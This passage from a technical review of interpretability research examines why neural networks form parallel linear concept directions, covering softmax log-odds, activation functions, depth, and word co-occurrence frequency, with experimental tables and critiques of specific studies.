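The result depends heavily on the form of the labels. Suppose the network instead has one output for each coloured shape, with a target of 1 for the correct combination and 0 for the others. The code with units for square, circle, red and blue can no longer fit the targets. For the "red square" output, the weights for square and red must add up to 1 and the weights for circle and blue must add up to 0, so the four weights add up to 1. But this output must also be 0 for red circles and for blue squares, which requires the same four weights to add up to 0. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' formula for linear networks, which gives a final score of 0 in this case.

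This also helps to explain why semantic structure faded in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, whose networks had a separate label for each combination. In the solutions of Wang and colleagues, all examples with the same labels also collapse to a single point, but the points lie at the corners of a square (or a cube, for three concepts) instead of being equally far apart. Directions can therefore be perfectly parallel even when each class collapses. The labels may not be the only reason the two results differ, because Zhao and colleagues used a different loss.

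### What softmax adds in a language model

The log-odds account cannot explain parallel directions in general, because networks trained with squared error have no log-odds to match. But the same algebra applies whenever a linear output must match targets in which a concept has the same effect in every context.

A language model's vocabulary has tokens for combinations of concepts, such as "king" and "queen", rather than separate outputs for royalty and gender. With squared error, combination labels work against parallel directions, but a softmax can change this because it works with logarithms. The table compares two contexts that leave gender open and make the male word four times as likely as the female one, but differ in how likely the person is to be royal.

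| Quantity | Royal with probability 0.5 | Royal with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "king" | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Probability of "queen" | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Probability of "man" | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Probability of "woman" | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Log-odds, king to queen | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Log-odds, man to woman | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Difference, king minus queen | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Difference, man minus woman | 0.30 | 0.06 |

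In a softmax model, the dot products between the context vectors and the two gender directions must equal the log-odds, which are the same for both pairs of words. A model with linear outputs and a squared-error loss would instead learn the probabilities, so its dot products must equal the differences in probability within each pair. Going from the first context to the second raises one difference and lowers the other, so the two gender directions cannot be parallel. The log-odds account is therefore still useful for explaining why directions between tokens in language models can be parallel even though the tokens stand for combinations.

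### Random tasks in a continuous space

The labels in Wang and colleagues' theorem directly specify the concepts. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, gave networks less direct information. In their main experiments, each trial has a hidden point drawn uniformly from a square, with both coordinates between −0.5 and 0.5. The network receives 20 noisy observations of the point, each scrambled by a fixed random network. It must then report which side of each of several random straight lines the point is on. Each line is a separate task, and the network learns all the tasks at once.

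The main network was recurrent, meaning it updates one set of activations at each time step. After training it, Vafidis and colleagues fixed its weights and fitted a linear map from its final activations to the two coordinates. They fitted this map on three quarters of the square and tested it on the remaining quarter, which is a form of probe transfer.

The median r² (the share of variation in the coordinates that the map explains) was 0.96 in the unseen quarter, compared with 0.97 when the map was fitted on all four quarters. Noise limits how well any method can do, and averaging all 20 observations before scrambling would give an r² of 0.976. The network therefore lost little information and stored most of it in a consistent linear form.

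Vafidis and colleagues also varied the number of tasks and the number of hidden coordinates, training five networks for each setting. Transfer was poor when there were fewer tasks than coordinates and improved once there were at least as many. The change was gradual for recurrent networks when there were many coordinates, while small GPT-2-style transformers did almost perfectly as soon as the two numbers were equal. This matches the theory. In a plane, knowing a point's distance from one line doesn't tell you where along the line it lies, but knowing its distances from two crossing lines is enough to locate it.

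The tasks contain some linear structure because every boundary is a straight line in the hidden space. Vafidis and colleagues also tested non-linear boundaries and report that linear representations still emerged. Their theory covers smooth boundaries that look nearly straight at the scale of the noise, but does not generally cover sharper curves. They report the same outcome for correlated inputs, which matter because real concepts rarely vary independently. Replacing the ReLU in the scrambling network with a quadratic function also made almost no difference.

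### Why noise helps

These networks had a sigmoid output (the two-outcome version of softmax) for each task and a cross-entropy loss, so they are not a test of what happens without log-odds. The theory itself relies on log-odds. A network given noisy observations should output the probability that the point lies on one side of a line, rather than only which side it is on. This probability depends on the point's distance from the line, so the probabilities for enough lines determine the point's position.

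The step from probabilities to a linear representation is only approximate. The average of 20 observations has a standard error of about 0.045 in each direction. At one, two and three standard errors from a line, the ideal log-odds are about 1.7, 3.8 and 6.6, so they grow faster than the distance. The square is more than 20 standard errors wide, so many points are much too far from the line for a linear function of distance to approximate the log-odds well. The theory is therefore a better explanation of why a network should contain the coordinates than of why a linear map recovers them so accurately.

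The theory also implies that training without noise should work less well, because every ideal probability would then be 0 or 1 and carry no information about distance. Networks trained without noise did not form the two-dimensional sheet of stable states that represented the point in the other networks. Vafidis and colleagues then reasoned that extra noise might help further, so they trained networks with different amounts of noise and tested them all with the same amount. Networks trained with more noise transferred better, although they classified fewer training examples correctly. With enough noise, networks trained on three tasks could perform as well as networks trained on twelve.

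This is some of the clearer evidence for separating the two accounts that rely on cross-entropy. Noise makes the probabilities that the network matches in the log-odds account more informative, but it removes the certainty that the gradient-descent account requires. Of the two, only the log-odds account naturally predicts that more noise would improve transfer. However, noise could also improve transfer for an unrelated reason, by discouraging networks from relying on small details of the input. Noise isn't necessary in general, since the theorem of Wang and colleagues doesn't involve any. Their labels separate the concepts directly, so the network doesn't have to work out distances from a boundary.

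### Recovering concepts from a single class label

Most image classifiers learn one label per picture rather than one per concept. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) prove in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* that one label per picture can also be enough. In their model of the data, each picture comes from a latent vector z of length 1, whose components might stand for properties such as size and position. Each class c has a central vector v_c, and the latent vectors for that class cluster around it with a probability density proportional to exp(κ v_c · z), where a larger κ means a tighter cluster. An unknown non-linear function turns z into the picture, and different vectors always give different pictures.

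The network has a non-linear encoder followed by a linear classifier and a softmax. If it reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy and there are enough class centres, spread widely enough, its representation is a linear function of the latent vector z. Directions that are parallel in the latent space are therefore also parallel in the representation.

If classes c and d are equally common, the true log-odds between them for a picture with latent vector z are κ(v_c − v_d) · z, where v_c and v_d are the class centres. For example, if κ is 10, v_c is (1, 0), v_d is (0, 1) and z is (0.8, 0.6), the log-odds are 10 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 2. The classifier's log-odds are also a dot product, between its representation and a difference of class weights. If they equal the true log-odds for enough pairs of classes, the representation must be linear in z. The theorem is thus a version of the log-odds account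 for continuous concepts. Its main assumption is that the true log-odds are already linear in the latent variables.

Reizinger and colleagues tested the result on synthetic data, measuring how well a linear map recovers z from the representation.

| Cluster shape | Latent dimensions | Classes | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed, κ = 10 | 5 | 100 | 99.8% |
| As assumed, κ = 10 | 10 | 100 | 97.2% |
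| As assumed, κ = 10 | 20 | 100 | 82.1% |
| As assumed, κ = 10 | 5 | 10 | 97.5% |
| As assumed, κ = 50 | 5 | 100 | 65.5% |
| Normal distribution | 5 | 100 | 99.6% |
| Laplace distribution | 5 | 100 | 85.4% |

The last two rows violate the assumptions, but only the Laplace distribution scored much worse. This fits the log-odds argument, because normal clusters with equal spread also have linear log-odds, while Laplace clusters do not. The low score for κ = 50 is more of a problem, since that setting satisfies the assumptions. Reizinger and colleagues connect it to samples crowding around the class centres. Tighter clusters also overlap less, so more of the class probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Low noise may have harmed transfer in Vafidis and colleagues' experiments for the same reason.

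Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar theorem for networks that learn to tell individual training examples apart, so the labels need not be meaningful. Each example shares a label with its altered copies. In all but one setting, class labels gave a higher R² than these individual labels.

### What networks keep about a picture

Reizinger and colleagues trained networks to predict the category of objects in computer-generated images, then tried to read other properties from the representation. For images of 3D shapes in a room, the correlation between true and predicted object size was 0.99 for a convolutional network and 0.21 for a linear map from the pixels. For dSprites, a set of images of simple flat shapes, the correlation for horizontal position was already 0.92 from the pixels and rose to 0.99 with a network. The comparison with pixels shows that the network's non-linear processing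 helped, but an untrained network might provide some of the same benefit.

The theorem also doesn't fully explain these results, because it requires every latent variable to affect the class probabilities. In dSprites, every shape appears at every position, so position doesn't help predict the category. A network could reach the lowest loss while discarding position completely, as the collapsed solutions of Wang and colleagues discard everything except the labels. The trained networks kept position, perhaps because they had not collapsed or because their architecture tends to preserve it.

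For the test on natural images, Reizinger and colleagues used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, both trained to classify ImageNet pictures. They trained linear classifiers on the second-to-last layer of each network to predict attributes that human annotators had assigned to pictures in a related dataset, ImageNet-X. They balanced the examples so that chance was 50%, repeated the sampling ten times and corrected for 85 comparisons. The classifiers predicted most attributes, including ones related to shape and texture, with above-chance accuracy.

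They ran the same test on the raw pixels and on both networks with random weights. Some attributes, such as whether a picture is darker or brighter than usual, could be read even from these, so training does not explain why they are readable. The significance tests compared each accuracy with 50% rather than with the untrained network's accuracy, which would have been more relevant. Reizinger and colleagues also accept that the annotated attributes are probably not the true latent variables. The probes do not test for parallel directions. Training a probe for "darker" on pictures of animals and testing it on pictures of vehicles would be more informative.

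Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested whether representations are additive. They compared ViT-B/16's representation of a picture containing two objects, such as an elephant and a pink ball, with the sum of its representations of each object alone. Over ten examples, the cosine similarity was significantly higher than the baseline similarity between the two single-object representations. The same test on raw pixels found no significant difference.

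But this baseline is too easy to beat. Even if the network represented the combined picture as just an elephant, the sum would be closer to that representation than the ball's representation is. For example, if the representations of the ball and the elephant have equal length and a cosine of 0.5, their sum has a cosine of 0.87 with the elephant's. Klindt and colleagues also give a more direct example, in which the representation of a pink ball, minus that of a ball, plus that of an elephant, is approximately that of a pink elephant. Repeating this with many objects and colours would test whether each colour has a consistent direction.

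### Isolating the effect of the loss

The experiments above usually change the training objective together with the data, the network or the measure of linearity, so they can't show how much the objective contributes to linearity. A better experiment would train the same transformer on the same synthetic text, with known concepts, under several objectives. These should include predicting the next token, filling in masked tokens and a contrastive task, in which the model picks the true partner of a passage from a set of alternatives.

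These three objectives are similar, because contrastive training usually applies a softmax to the candidates' scores, so the ideal scores are again logarithms of probability ratios, up to a constant. Reizinger and colleagues note that earlier work proved that contrastive learning recovers latent variables linearly under suitable assumptions. Similar parallelism scores under all three objectives would therefore not be evidence against the log-odds account. The comparison needs a fourth version that predicts the next token with linear outputs and a squared-error loss.

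Masked models usually see the text on both sides of a gap, which changes the attention pattern as well as the task. Training another model with two-sided attention to predict only the final token of each passage would separate the two effects. Researchers should also compare the models at similar accuracy, since the parallelism score can rise and fall during training.

In the royalty example, a model that fits the probabilities can have parallel gender directions at the output if it uses a softmax, but not if it uses squared error. The hidden layers are more interesting to test because the algebra doesn't determine their geometry. If directions in the middle layers were equally parallel under both losses, the cause would more likely be the data or the linear operations inside the network. If they were less parallel under squared error, as at the output, this would suggest that the softmax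 also shapes earlier layers.

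## Changing the architecture

If concept directions depended only on the data, the loss and the linear output layer, networks that share these but have different hidden layers should have similar parallelism scores. The simplest way to test this is to change the activation function, the non-linear function that each hidden unit applies to its input.

### Tanh follows the labels and ReLU keeps more of the inputs

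Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, trained networks with one hidden layer that used either ReLU or tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. In their simplest task, the inputs form four clusters around random points, with two clusters for each of two labels. This is like classifying red and blue squares and circles by shape, where the network can ignore colour.

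Both kinds of network learned the label well. In tanh networks, the label's parallelism score and probe transfer were high, and distinctions the task did not require, such as colour in this example, became harder to read during training. In ReLU networks, these distinctions became easier to read, and the hidden layer kept more of the inputs' geometry.

The difference comes from how a hidden unit's input weights change during training. Each example changes them in proportion to the network's error on that example multiplied by the slope of the activation function at the unit's total input. Suppose each coloured shape has its own input unit, and a hidden unit that favours the answer "square" starts with a weight of 0.5 for red squares and −0.5 for blue ones. ReLU has a slope of 1 at 0.5 and 0 at −0.5, so of the two, only red squares change the weights. The unit responds increasingly strongly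 to red squares, while its weight for blue squares stays at −0.5.

Tanh has the same slope at 0.5 and −0.5, so both weights rise. The weight for red squares then rises more slowly as tanh levels off, and the other weight catches up. If the errors on the two inputs stay equal, the weights reach about 2 and 1.92 at the same time, and the unit responds almost equally to all squares.

This explanation suggests that tanh and ReLU networks differ because tanh levels off on both sides, but tanh is also nearly straight around zero, unlike ReLU. To separate the two properties, Alleman and colleagues clipped ReLU at 1, so that it levels off on both sides but still has a corner at zero. The clipped networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting ReLU so that it was straight around zero had only a modest effect. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the clipped version could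 easily have behaved like ordinary ReLU.

They also varied how closely the arrangement of the inputs matched the labels. At one extreme, clusters with the same label sat at opposite corners of a square, and neither kind of network developed parallel directions. With even a slightly better match, tanh networks discarded most of the input structure, while ReLU networks changed gradually. Heavy noise in the training inputs made tanh networks behave more like ReLU networks.

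Tanh does not produce parallel directions regardless of the task. In tasks with 8 or 32 input clusters and many random labels, the targets had little parallel structure, and the hidden layer's parallelism score was also low. The contrast between the two activation functions also appeared in networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers and, to varying degrees, in convolutional networks trained on photographs.

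These results count against any account in which the loss and the output layer alone determine the geometry. Both kinds of network had a cross-entropy loss and a linear readout, and in the main experiments Alleman and colleagues fixed the readout's weights at +1 or −1. The results do not contradict the theorems of Jiang and colleagues, because those theorems assume that no hidden layer constrains the context vectors.

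### When ReLU reverses the directions

Yang and colleagues extended their theory to very wide networks with one non-linear hidden layer. For erf, an S-shaped function similar to tanh, the final score is close to the one for linear networks. For ReLU, the score depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. This matches an earlier finding by Alleman and colleagues. Yang and colleagues present their result as an explanation of that finding, so the match is not a successful prediction.

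Suppose the targets contain no interaction between shape and colour, and the two concepts are equally strong in both inputs and targets. The theory predicts that a linear network then always ends with a score of 1, while a ReLU network does so only if νₓ, the ratio of interaction to shape in the inputs, is at most 1. The table gives the final scores from the theory's formula, measured on the values that enter the activation function.

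| νₓ | Score of the inputs | Final score, linear network | Final score, ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.33 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 1 | −0.08 |
| 10 | −0.82 | 1 | −0.50 |

As νₓ grows without limit, the ReLU score approaches −1. At that limit, the shape directions are fully reversed between colours, so a shape probe trained on red objects would get most blue ones wrong. A small slope for negative inputs makes reversal less likely. With a slope of 0.2 instead of 0, the threshold for reversal rises from 1 to 2.25.

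A threshold at νₓ = 1 would be a risky prediction because none of the rival accounts predicts one. Yang and colleagues compared their theory with simulated networks, but their image experiments tested neither the threshold nor the reversal. A direct test would be to train ReLU and tanh networks on the same shape and colour labels, using inputs in which red squares resemble blue circles more than blue squares.

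### Why activation functions weaken parallel directions

The activation function also affects the parallelism score directly, whatever the network has learned. Yang and colleagues prove that the score after the function equals the score before it multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. This result, which they call the attenuation law, means that the function cannot raise a positive score and generally lowers it.

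An example with two hidden units shows how this happens. The shape directions at the start of the table are parallel, because going from circle to square adds (4, 2) for both colours.

| Quantity | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input for a red square | 3 | −1 |
| Input for a red circle | −1 | −3 |
| Input for a blue square | 1 | 3 |
| Input for a blue circle | −3 | 1 |
| Red direction after ReLU | 3 | 0 |
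| Blue direction after ReLU | 1 | 2 |
| Red direction after tanh | 1.76 | 0.23 |
| Blue direction after tanh | 1.76 | 0.23 |

ReLU replaces negative inputs with zero, which affects red and blue objects differently, and the cosine falls from 1 to 0.45. For a very wide network of random ReLU units, the formula gives 1/(π − 1), or about 0.47. Tanh treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically, so the cosine stays at 1. The difference between tanh and ReLU networks may therefore come partly from applying the function itself, as well as from what the weights learn.

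The proof covers erf, ReLU and versions of ReLU with a slope for negative inputs. It assumes that the layer is very wide and its units' inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. The law can fail in a small network. Suppose the shape direction entering the activation function is (1, 0.5) for red objects and (1, −0.5) for blue ones, so the score is 0.6. If the second unit's inputs are all negative, ReLU sets them to zero, and both directions can become (1, 0), which raises the score to 1.

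Training can also produce units that avoid this drop in score. The ReLU code of Wang and colleagues, which has a separate unit for each shape and each colour, keeps a score of exactly 1. The score falls to 0.47 only when units mix shape and colour at random. The law therefore describes typical mixtures of concepts, and a network can learn exceptions.

### Removing GELU from trained transformers

The attenuation law suggests that removing an activation function from a trained model should make its concept directions more parallel. Yang and colleagues tested this in transformers that use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. They replaced GELU with the identity, which leaves its input unchanged, in the block just before where they measured activations. Where the activation function gates other values, they removed only the gate's non-linear part. They did not retrain the models.

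One experiment used a 24-block version of DINOv3, an image model from Meta. It tested the model on 4,000 pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres, changing one block at a time. The parallelism score for shape rose or stayed the same in every layer.

For language, they used Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, and changed only the last of its 35 blocks. The 18 concepts were translations between two languages, each with 80 word pairs such as "man" and "hombre". To score parallelism, they took the difference between the words in each pair, then averaged the cosine between these differences over all 3,160 combinations of two pairs. They also trained a probe on half the word pairs to tell the languages apart and tested it on the other half.

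| Measure in Gemma 4 E2B | With GELU | GELU replaced | Concepts that did not get worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average parallelism score | 0.207 | 0.242 | 18 of 18 |
| Average accuracy on new word pairs | 94.4% | 95.3% | 17 of 18 |

The rise in parallelism is consistent but small. If each difference consists of a shared direction plus a part specific to the word, the shared part grew from about a fifth of the squared length to about a quarter. The effect on the probe is even smaller. Each concept had 80 test words, and on average the probe got less than one more of them right. French–Spanish, the only concept that got worse, fell from 85.0% to 83.8%, a difference of one word. The 18 concepts are also not independent, because 15 of them have English on one side.

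The other accounts do not clearly predict that disrupting the last block of a trained model would make directions there more parallel. But this prediction depends little on the details of Yang and colleagues' theory. A linear map keeps parallel differences parallel and a non-linear one usually does not, so anyone who knew that parallel directions entered the block could have expected some improvement.

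Other causes remain possible because replacing GELU with the identity changes more than the shape of the function. GELU reduces most negative inputs to nearly zero, while the identity leaves them unchanged, so the layer may add a much larger vector to the residual stream. Yang and colleagues do not report results for removing the whole feedforward layer or for replacing GELU with another non-linear function. If either change raised the score as much, the cause would be the layer's contribution as a whole, not its non-linearity.

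Even a convincing version of this test would show only what weakens parallel directions. Removing GELU can preserve these directions only if they have already formed elsewhere.

### Depth in networks trained on labels

For deep linear networks, Yang and colleagues derive how the final score depends on the number of hidden layers, L. They assume that every layer strengthens a given part of the data by the same factor. The ratio of interaction to shape in the last hidden layer is then

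νₓ^(1/(L+1)) · ν_y^(L/(L+1)).

With one hidden layer, this is the square root of νₓν_y, as before. As depth increases, the inputs matter less and the score approaches that of the targets. If νₓ is 1 and ν_y is 0.25, the score is 0.33 with one hidden layer, 0.50 with four and 0.55 with eight, and it approaches 0.60 as more layers are added.

Within one network, the score should also change steadily from the inputs to the last hidden layer. Both effects reverse if the inputs are more parallel than the targets, so under this theory depth has no general tendency to produce linear representations. With νₓ at 0.25 and ν_y at 1, for example, the final score falls from 0.33 with one hidden layer to 0.08 with eight.

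Yang and colleagues trained small ResNets with 2, 4, 6 and 8 blocks on pictures of coloured shapes, with ν_y set to 0.25 and 20 random seeds per depth. The final score was higher in deeper networks, and in the 8-block network it increased from layer to layer. The shape score also rose through the layers of DINOv3, although that model did not learn from shape and colour labels.

The ResNet results agree with the theory but are a weak test of it. Layers near the output usually resemble the labels more, so many theories would predict that the score rises when the labels are more parallel than the pictures. Giving each coloured shape its own label would be more informative. The formula predicts that adding layers would then lower the score if the pictures were already partly parallel.

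### The comparison with the visual cortex

Yang and colleagues also looked for a rise in parallelism in the brain, using public recordings from two macaques that viewed pictures of objects. They compared area V4 with the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which processes visual information at a later stage. Four object categories covered every combination of two concepts, whether an object has limbs and whether it is natural. Animals have limbs and are natural, tables only have limbs, fruits are only natural, and boats are neither natural nor limbed.

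The recordings covered 168 sites in IT and 88 in V4, so the researchers repeatedly drew 88 IT sites at random to match. The parallelism score was higher in IT by 0.68 for both concepts, limbs and naturalness. A probe for limbs trained on natural objects and tested on artificial ones, or the reverse, was right 60% of the time in IT and 37% in V4. For naturalness, the figures were 66% and 39%.

The V4 figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the directions partly reversed between contexts. This is consistent with a low score early in the visual system, but with only four categories, the result may depend on which ones the researchers chose. Tables and boats differ in outline, size and texture as well as in whether they have limbs. The public data include only eight objects per category, and one monkey contributed only 18 of the V4 sites.

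Earlier work had found that IT separates visual properties more cleanly than V4, so the direction of the difference was not very surprising. Yang and colleagues reason that later areas are closer to behaviour and learning signals, and so resemble the last layers of a trained network. But neurons in IT also respond more consistently than neurons in V4 when an object moves or changes size, which could make category directions more parallel even if labels play no role.

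### The middle layers of language models

In language models, the clearest linear structure often appears well before the output. Lee and colleagues review studies in which probes and steering for sentiment worked best in the middle layers and less well in later ones. Probes for time and place stopped improving about halfway through the network. In a 28-layer model, probing and steering for six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, worked best at layer 15. Most of the non-linear codes that Lee and colleagues list come from studies of the last layer.

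The softmax theories concern only the last layer and do not explain this pattern, but the pattern does not refute them. The last layer has to predict one token, so it may discard any information about the text's general sentiment that does not help with that prediction.

According to the depth formula, the parallelism score in a balanced linear network moves steadily from its value at the inputs to its value at the last layer, so it cannot peak in between. If scores in language models peak in the middle layers, some other process must cause the peak, such as early layers combining words into concepts and late layers turning those concepts into predictions.

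The evidence that parallelism scores peak in the middle layers is weaker than it may seem, because most of the studies measured something else. A probe can become more accurate because the activations are less noisy, even if the directions are no more parallel. Steering in a late layer may also fail because few layers remain to act on the change. Lee and colleagues list the stronger linear structure in middle layers as an open problem. To find out whether that structure involves parallel directions, researchers would have to measure the parallelism score of the same concepts at every layer, in both trained and untrained models.

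### What the linear-reader theorem proves

The linear-reader account is the most obvious candidate for explaining the middle layers, because it also applies before the output. Its formal version, a 2026 theorem called Invariant Subspace Necessity, holds that any feature a later layer reads through a matrix must occupy a subspace that does not change with context.

The proof begins with a reader that takes the dot product of the activations h with a fixed vector w. If two contexts must produce the same reading, the difference between their activations must be perpendicular to w. One can therefore split h into a component that carries the feature and a remainder perpendicular to w. The theorem defines the invariant subspace as the span of these feature-carrying components.

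This construction guarantees less than the theorem's name suggests. The proof requires the split to be unique, which forces the component that carries the feature to be a multiple of w. The invariant subspace is therefore just the direction along which the reader measures. The theorem does not imply that concept directions are parallel, since even the nearly opposite directions (1, 5) and (1, −5) from the earlier example satisfy it.

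A second, more substantive claim, the Self-Reference Property, predicts that the activation for a class name, such as "mammal", points in the same direction as the activations for texts about that class. The proof also assumes that the feature has a single direction and that the name expresses it clearly.

### Eight classification tasks

The researchers who proved the theorem tested this claim on eight classification tasks in four models. Each text, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower", described a class without naming it. For each attention head, they compared its output for the text with its centred outputs for the class names and chose the best match. They reported the most accurate head for each task. The table gives the results for the largest and smallest models, along with GPT-2's accuracy when it chose the class name to which it assigned the highest probability after the text.

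| Task | Chance | Best head, Llama 3 8B | Best head, GPT-2 small | GPT-2's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 17% | 84% | 25% | 35% |
| Countries | 20% | 83% | 38% | 26% |
| Cartoon characters | 17% | 54% | 21% | 17% |
| Authors | 17% | 63% | 20% | 13% |
| Languages | 17% | 89% | 88% | 16% |
| Emotions | 17% | 52% | 17% | 50% |
| Fruits | 25% | 59% | 34% | 38% |
| Companies | 25% | 80% | 29% | 30% |

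The results for Llama 3 are well above chance, so class names often point towards related texts. The scores are somewhat inflated if the researchers chose the best head using the same texts they measured accuracy on. GPT-2 applies the same kinds of matrix to its activations, but most of its results are close to chance.

A supporter of the theorem could argue that GPT-2 never learned most of these classes, which is plausible for authors, since GPT-2 could not name them either, but not for emotions. GPT-2 chose the right emotion half the time while its best head did no better than guessing, so information about emotions reached the linear output without any single head representing it in the predicted way. Several heads may carry the information together, but that would make the property less general than the theorem suggests.

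Even success on these tasks would not favour the linear-reader account over its rivals. The data-geometry account also predicts similar activations for a word such as "mammal" and descriptions of mammals, because they appear in similar contexts. The log-odds account predicts that a text about France will raise the probability of "France", which requires some alignment at the output.

### Experiments that would remove the linear reader

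In all four models, the parts that read the residual stream were linear, and none of the tests removed or replaced them. The GELU experiment changed what a feedforward layer writes to the stream, but it also left these parts linear.

The closest existing evidence comes from networks that keep a linear reader but differ in other ways. The tanh and ReLU networks of Alleman and colleagues had the same readout and solved the same tasks, but their parallelism scores differed. Some recurrent networks store a token's position in a non-linear code, even though matrices read their activations. A linear reader therefore does not guarantee parallel directions, but it could still encourage them.

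Testing whether a linear reader causes linear representations is difficult because some changes to the architecture leave a linear reader in place. For example, replacing the dot product at the output with the squared distance between the context vector h and each token's vector w would leave the reader linear in h. The squared distance equals |h|² − 2h · w + |w|², and |h|² is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax. Placing a small neural network before the output would also leave a linear reader, because that network would start by multiplying h by a matrix.

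A better test would apply a fixed non-linear function, such as the sine, to every activation before any layer reads it. The activations would need a fixed scale, because otherwise the network could keep them close to zero, where the sine is almost a straight line. If a transformer trained this way reached the same loss but the directions in its middle layers were less parallel, then layers that read activations linearly would be a likely cause of the parallelism in ordinary transformers. If the directions were just as parallel, the data would be the more likely cause.

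## How word frequency and co-occurrence affect linearity

The log-odds and data-geometry accounts differ on how frequency affects linearity. On the log-odds account, a relation that appears in ten times as many sentences should be no more linear, as long as the ratios between word probabilities stay the same. The more frequent relation should become linear sooner on the data-geometry account, and a rare one may never become linear.

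For language models, the main evidence comes from factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. Hernandez and colleagues had found that a linear approximation of the model works much better for some relations than others. It worked for over 80% of countries and their largest cities, but for under 30% of stars and their constellations. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked whether frequency explains such differences. In their survey, Lee and colleagues list this study as the only empirical analysis of when the linear representation hypothesis holds.

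### How to fit a linear relational embedding

A linear relational embedding (LRE) is an affine map that approximates how a model gets from a subject to the related object. To fit one for musicians and their instruments, a researcher gives the model prompts such as "Miles Davis plays the", each preceded by a few examples of the relation. Let s be the activations for the subject in a middle layer, and o the activations at the last token in the last layer, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The model computes o from s with a non-linear function, o = F(s).

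The Jacobian J of F is a matrix that gives the rate at which each number in o changes with each number in s. Merullo and colleagues average J over eight examples to get a matrix W, and average F(s) − Js to get a constant vector b. The LRE is then o ≈ Ws + b.

Suppose s and o were single numbers and the model computed o = s². The tangents at s = 1 and s = 3 are 2s − 1 and 6s − 9, so their average is 4s − 5. The average gives 3 instead of 4 at s = 2, and 19 instead of 36 at s = 6. If the model instead computed o = 4s − 5, every tangent would be that line, and the average would be right everywhere. An LRE that works for subjects outside the eight examples is therefore evidence that the model's computation is nearly linear across the relation.

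Merullo and colleagues measure the quality of an LRE in two ways. Faithfulness is how often the LRE predicts the same object as the model. Causality is how often an edit to the subject's activations changes the model's answer as intended. For example, to change the answer for Miles Davis to "guitar", a researcher uses W in reverse to calculate what to add to the activations for Miles Davis, then runs the rest of the model. Merullo and colleagues generally prefer causality because faithfulness can be high when a model gives the same answer to almost every prompt, as early checkpoints often do.

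An LRE can be perfect even if the steps from subject to object are not parallel. Suppose W rotates every vector by 90 degrees, so that it maps France at (1, 0) to Paris at (0, 1) and Japan at (0, 1) to Tokyo at (−1, 0). The two steps are (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), which are at right angles, yet W maps both countries to their capitals without error. LRE results are therefore only indirectly comparable with parallelism scores.

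### Frequency and linearity in OLMo and GPT-J

Merullo and colleagues used 25 factual relations with 10,488 different subjects and objects. They excluded one relation from the analysis because 74% of its answers were "Antarctica". They tested two open language models, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, at eight checkpoints each, from 41 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. They also tested the fully trained GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

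OLMo's developers published enough information to reconstruct the exact batches of text used in training, so Merullo and colleagues could count how often each subject and object had appeared in the same sequence by each checkpoint. For GPT-J, they had to count co-occurrences within whole documents, which gives slightly higher numbers.

Causality correlated more strongly with the average number of subject-object co-occurrences in a relation (0.82) than with the frequency of subjects alone (0.66) or objects alone (0.59). Average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations with more than about 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B, though some relations with fewer also had good LREs. Larger models may need fewer co-occurrences, but Merullo and colleagues note that three models are too few to establish this.

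The threshold did not depend on the stage of training. A relation that reached 1,000 co-occurrences within the first 41 billion tokens was about 49 times as common in the text as one that reached that count only after the full 2 trillion, yet both were likely to have good LREs. Training time alone therefore does not explain the correlation.

The data-geometry account can explain a threshold in total counts. In Yang and colleagues' linear networks, a pattern initially grows exponentially, so it reaches a given size when its strength multiplied by the training time reaches a fixed value. If the strength is proportional to how often the pair co-occurs, this product is proportional to the number of co-occurrences so far. But this explanation is loose and post hoc. The log-odds account gives no comparable reason to expect a threshold, although a model that has seen only a few examples can't estimate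 ratios reliably.

Merullo and colleagues expected more frequent relations to have better LREs, because earlier work had found something similar in word vectors. The result could have contradicted this prediction, but it does little to distinguish between the four accounts, since all of them are consistent with poor directions for rare words.

### A relation that the model knows but does not represent linearly

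Perhaps frequency matters only because models are more accurate on common facts. Causality also tends to be higher when the model answers more accurately after seeing five examples (the correlation is 0.74 in OLMo-7B). In the final model, accuracy and causality differ by less than 11 percentage points on average.

Star constellations are the clearest exception. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, but causality was only 44%. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average in the training set. The relation between companies and their products, which is also rare, showed a similar gap. Accurate recall is therefore not enough to produce an LRE, meaning a single affine map that captures the relation. Merullo and colleagues do not establish how the model recalls these facts.

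Causality can be low even when the code is linear. For example, the model may have copied information about the star to other positions in the text by the layer where the researcher makes the edit. The edit would then fail even if each copy were linear.

At one checkpoint during training, causality for foods and their countries was instead higher than accuracy, at 65% compared with 42%. Linear structure can therefore appear before the model answers reliably, just as probes for verb agreement in Pythia succeeded before the model chose the right verb.

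Frequency correlated less strongly with causality (0.42) for eight relations that depend on common sense, such as the colour of the outside of a fruit. Co-occurrence is a poorer measure for these relations because a text can explain what a historian does without using the phrase "researching history".

### Estimating frequency from linearity

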